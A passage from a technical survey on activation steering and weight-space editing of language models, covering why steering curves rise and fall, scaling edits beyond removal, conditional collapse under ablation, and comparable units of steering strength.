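Even a perfect fit would not show that the manifold is responsible, because normalisation alone produces the same formula. Let v have length 1. Before the model computes its next-token scores, it divides the stream h + m v by its length, up to a constant. The log-odds between two possible next tokens are therefore proportional to

(w·h + m(w·v)) / |h + m v|

where w is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, with the normalisation gains multiplied in. The squared length in the denominator is

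|h + m v|² = L + (m − m₀)²

where m₀ = −h·v and L is the squared length of the part of h perpendicular to v. Dividing by the length thus multiplies the numerator by a constant times (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−½). This is the preference formula with p = ½ and b = 0. Nothing in the derivation refers to normal or abnormal activations. The added vector simply takes up a growing share of a stream whose total size is fixed.

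The derivation covers only steering just before the final normalisation. Steering in a middle layer also changes the outputs of later layers. The mechanism also cannot produce p above ½, which is required for a preference curve to fall back instead of levelling off. Comparing the fitted L with the actual length of the activations could show how much is left for the manifold to explain.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for whole transformers that, as the steering strength m grows, the normalised residual stream approaches the steering direction v, so in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt. When they steered models towards mathematics at a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included words such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

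The decline of performance near m = 0 does not need a manifold either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a simplified model in which the steered vector goes directly to the unembedding. If p(y) is the original probability of token y, steering makes its probability proportional to

p(y) exp(m s(y))

For a difference-in-means vector, s(y) measures how much more likely token y is in texts with the concept than in texts without it. A token's probability rises as long as s(y) is above the current average of s over all tokens. This average rises with m, so the probability of most tokens first rises and then falls.

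For example, suppose a model chooses between "plain", "pleasant" and "ecstatic" with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the words have s values of 0, 1 and 2. At m = 2.25, the probabilities are 34%, 32% and 34%. At m = 4, they are 3%, 14% and 84%. The probability of "pleasant" peaks at 32% and then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. A moderate strength can therefore produce varied text about the concept, while at a high strength the model repeats a few extreme words.

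In the same model, the average prediction loss rises by approximately m² times half the variance of s. This increase has no term proportional to m, so steering slightly in either direction makes predictions worse. This assumes that the original predictions match the data perfectly. A real model does not predict every task perfectly, so the small improvements that Xu and colleagues observed are possible.

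Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. The probabilities of most concept tokens rose and fell as predicted. The loss on ordinary web text was lowest when the strength was near zero and levelled off at large strengths. The share of answers that showed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions that included cases where a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

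The curves are well established, and the manifold is one possible explanation for part of them. To support it directly, an experiment would have to measure how far steered activations lie from normal ones and show that this distance predicts the damage better than v's share of the stream does.

### Scaling beyond removal

The scaling edit W' = (I − a d dᵀ)W multiplies the component of W's output along d by 1 − a, so it can weaken, remove, amplify or reverse that component. Values of a between 1 and 2 reverse the component and shrink it, while values above 2 reverse it and enlarge it.

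If the log-odds of a behaviour rise by s for each unit along d, and the matrix writes c units along d, the edit changes the log-odds by −a s c. This change is linear in a, just as the effect of an added vector is linear in m, but it also depends on the input through c. Suppose s = 0.5 and two prompts have components of 1 and 4. Adding 2d raises the log-odds by 1 for both prompts. Scaling with a = −1 raises them by 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, which widens the gap between the prompts.

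Values of a far outside the range from 0 to 1 can work when the edit covers only a small part of the network. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited one attention head in layer 15 of Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve instruction following. It used a = 7, so the head's component along d became −6 times its original value. Accuracy on 271 new prompts rose from 21.4% to 58.1%.

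To find d, Astra ran the model on one text with and without this head and recorded the difference in the residual stream. It subtracted the average difference at early positions from the average difference at late positions, and kept the part that the head can write. So d is an effect of the head that builds up over a text.

Setting a = 7 might be useful partly because other parts of the network also write along d. If the head writes 1 whenever the rest of the network writes 6, removing the head's component leaves a total of 6, while multiplying it by −6 brings the total to 0. Such an edit also need not be very large. If the component along d is a tenth as long as the head's output, multiplying it by −6 lengthens the output by only 16%. These are possible explanations. Testing the same direction at several strengths would show whether 7 works better than 1 or 2.

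Astra also tried other scales, sometimes on a whole head or on the output of single MLP neurons:

| Model and task | Part scaled | Multiplied by | a | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, instructions | One direction in one head | −6 | 7 | 21.4 → 58.1 |
| 0.8B, GPQA science questions | One head | 0 | 1 | 25.3 → 29.7 |
| 0.8B, SciBench science problems | Three heads and one neuron | ½ and −1 | ½ and 2 | 1.4 → 18.5 |
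| 0.8B, medical questions | 21 neurons | 2 | −1 | 10.6 → 10.8 |
| 9B, instructions | One neuron | −32 | 33 | 89.3 → 91.1 |
| 9B, mathematics | One neuron | −1 | 2 | 97.7 → 97.4 |
| 9B, scientific programming | One head | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 → 3.1 |

Both moderate and extreme scales produced large effects, but only in the smaller model, which had more room to improve. The result in the last row reflects solving two problems out of 65 instead of one. Astra discarded the edits for medical questions and mathematics, and kept the original weights in 6 of 16 searches. As the brevity edit showed, amplifying a direction in every layer is much riskier than scaling one component.

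### When removal makes a conditional computation collapse

Removal at a = 1 can stop a behaviour from depending on a condition, so that a network that gave different answers to two inputs gives the same answer to both. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) derives when an edit has this effect.

The theory assumes that the sign of a score decides between two answers. It also assumes that the score is the sum of an unconditional part and several contributions, which Khemais calls carriers. Each carrier is a fixed direction times an amount that depends on the input. If k has length 1, the input-side edit W(I − k kᵀ) removes exactly one carrier, (k·x)Wk.

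Suppose the unconditional part gives inputs A and B a score of 1 each. Each of two carriers adds 2 for A and subtracts 2 for B, so A scores 5, B scores −3, and both answers are right. Removing both carriers leaves both inputs with a score of 1, so the network treats every input like A and is always wrong about B.

Khemais proves that both scores become their average, here (5 − 3)/2 = 1, if and only if two conditions hold. The parts that the edit removes must sum to zero across the pair, as 4 and −4 do, and the remaining parts must contribute equally to both scores. If only the second condition holds, the scores are still equal, but their shared value can differ from the original average.

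The same sum shows what happens at other strengths. Scaling both carriers by 1 − a gives A a score of 1 + 4(1 − a) and B a score of 1 − 4(1 − a):

| a | Score of A | Score of B | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −3 | Both right |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 | Both right |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | B about to change |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | B wrong |
| 1.25 | 0 | 2 | A about to change |
| 2 | −3 | 5 | Both wrong |

The scores change smoothly with a, but the answers change only at a = 0.75 and a = 1.25. Half-strength removal therefore doesn't change the answers in this example, and a = 2 reverses the condition instead of deleting it.

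The example also shows why removal can disagree with activation patching, which copies an activation from one input's run into another's. Copying one carrier from A to B raises B's score from −3 to 1 and changes the answer, but removing one carrier raises it only to −1 and leaves the answer the same. Each carrier therefore seems decisive under patching but dispensable under removal. The results differ because patching measures the difference between the carrier's values on the two inputs, while removal measures its value on one input.

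Components in real networks interact, because removing part of an attention head's output changes what the MLP in the same block receives. Khemais derived the size of this interaction and tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial conditional task. Over 39 combinations of removed components, the theory predicted the edited network less well where the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The last 25 combinations did not confirm the clear threshold between success and failure that the first 14 had suggested. A version of the criterion that allows for small deviations held for only one pair in ten, while collapse occurred in about four times as many, so the criterion misses most collapses.

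In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais looked for the same effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Khemais used patching to identify the components responsible in five versions of the task. Collapse and the disagreement between patching and removal appeared in most versions, but each was weak or absent in at least one. In three of the five, there was a measurable interaction between components in different layers, a case that the original theorem does not cover. The algebra is exact within its assumptions, but five mixed cases are little evidence that it can be used to predict how an edit will affect a real model.

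### Comparable units of strength

Adding a vector v with multiplier m produces a shift of size m|v|, so the shift depends on the length of v as well as the multiplier. A difference in means keeps its natural length, while principal components and probe directions often have length 1. The multipliers of 1 and 20 in FaithSteer-BENCH therefore do not mean that one method steers twenty times as hard. Activation lengths also differ between layers. If v has length 5 and m = 2, the shift has length 10, which is 20% of an activation of length 50 but only 2.5% of one of length 400 in a later layer.

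*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of each activation's own length:

h' = h + m|h|v/|v|

With this unit, m = 0.2 is a shift of 20% of the activation's length in any layer or model. But the size of the shift then varies between tokens, so a bias can no longer reproduce it. For example, the very long first-token activations of Llama and Qwen models receive a very large shift. *From Stories to Features* uses the layer's average length instead, which keeps the shift the same for every token.

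Relative length still ignores how much activations normally vary along v. A shift of 10 is 2.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation along v is 4, but only half a standard deviation if it is 20. Li and colleagues measured the strength of their truthfulness vectors in standard deviations, while methods that rotate activations use an angle. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) makes a similar correction for features from sparse autoencoders. It multiplies the strength by the ratio of the two models' average nonzero feature activations, so a model whose average is three times as high gets three times the strength.

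One can also measure strength in log-odds. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a probe with weight vector w and steers along w scaled to length 1. Each unit of m then raises the probe's log-odds by |w|. To reach target log-odds g₀ from a current value g, the smallest sufficient strength is

m = max(0, (g₀ − g)/|w|)

For a target probability of 90%, g₀ is 2.2. If g = −1.8 and |w| = 0.5, the formula gives m = 8. The intervention does not change an activation that already meets the target. A strength set this way has a clear meaning for the probe's output, but the model's behaviour may change more or less, since later layers need not use the probe's direction.

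For a rank-one weight update, the size of the shift also depends on the input. Three of the searches by Hu and colleagues ended with a rank-one update to the same matrix in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, meant to discourage words like "Wait" that kept the model in loops of reconsideration. With multipliers of 1, 0.1 and 1.67, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points, respectively. Only the multiplier of 1.67 gives the size of the shift directly, because Astra had scaled the input direction k so that k·x averaged 1 on the activations it targeted. Reports of a rank-one edit should therefore give the typical size of (k·x)u on relevant inputs as well as the multiplier.

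Some settings cannot adjust the strength of an intervention gradually. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that multiplies attention keys. The method's effect on the activations reached its maximum almost as soon as the multiplier rose, so the multiplier worked like a switch. Changing the number of edited layers gave gradual control.

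Different methods, such as addition, rotation and key scaling, are easiest to compare by their results, for example by the preference each produces at the same loss of utility. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend first finding the largest strength at which the output does not degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that most expresses the concept within a limit on lost quality. In the worked example of the decay formula, if utility starts at 4 and must not fall below 2.8, the best choice is m = 5, less than half the strength at which preference peaks.
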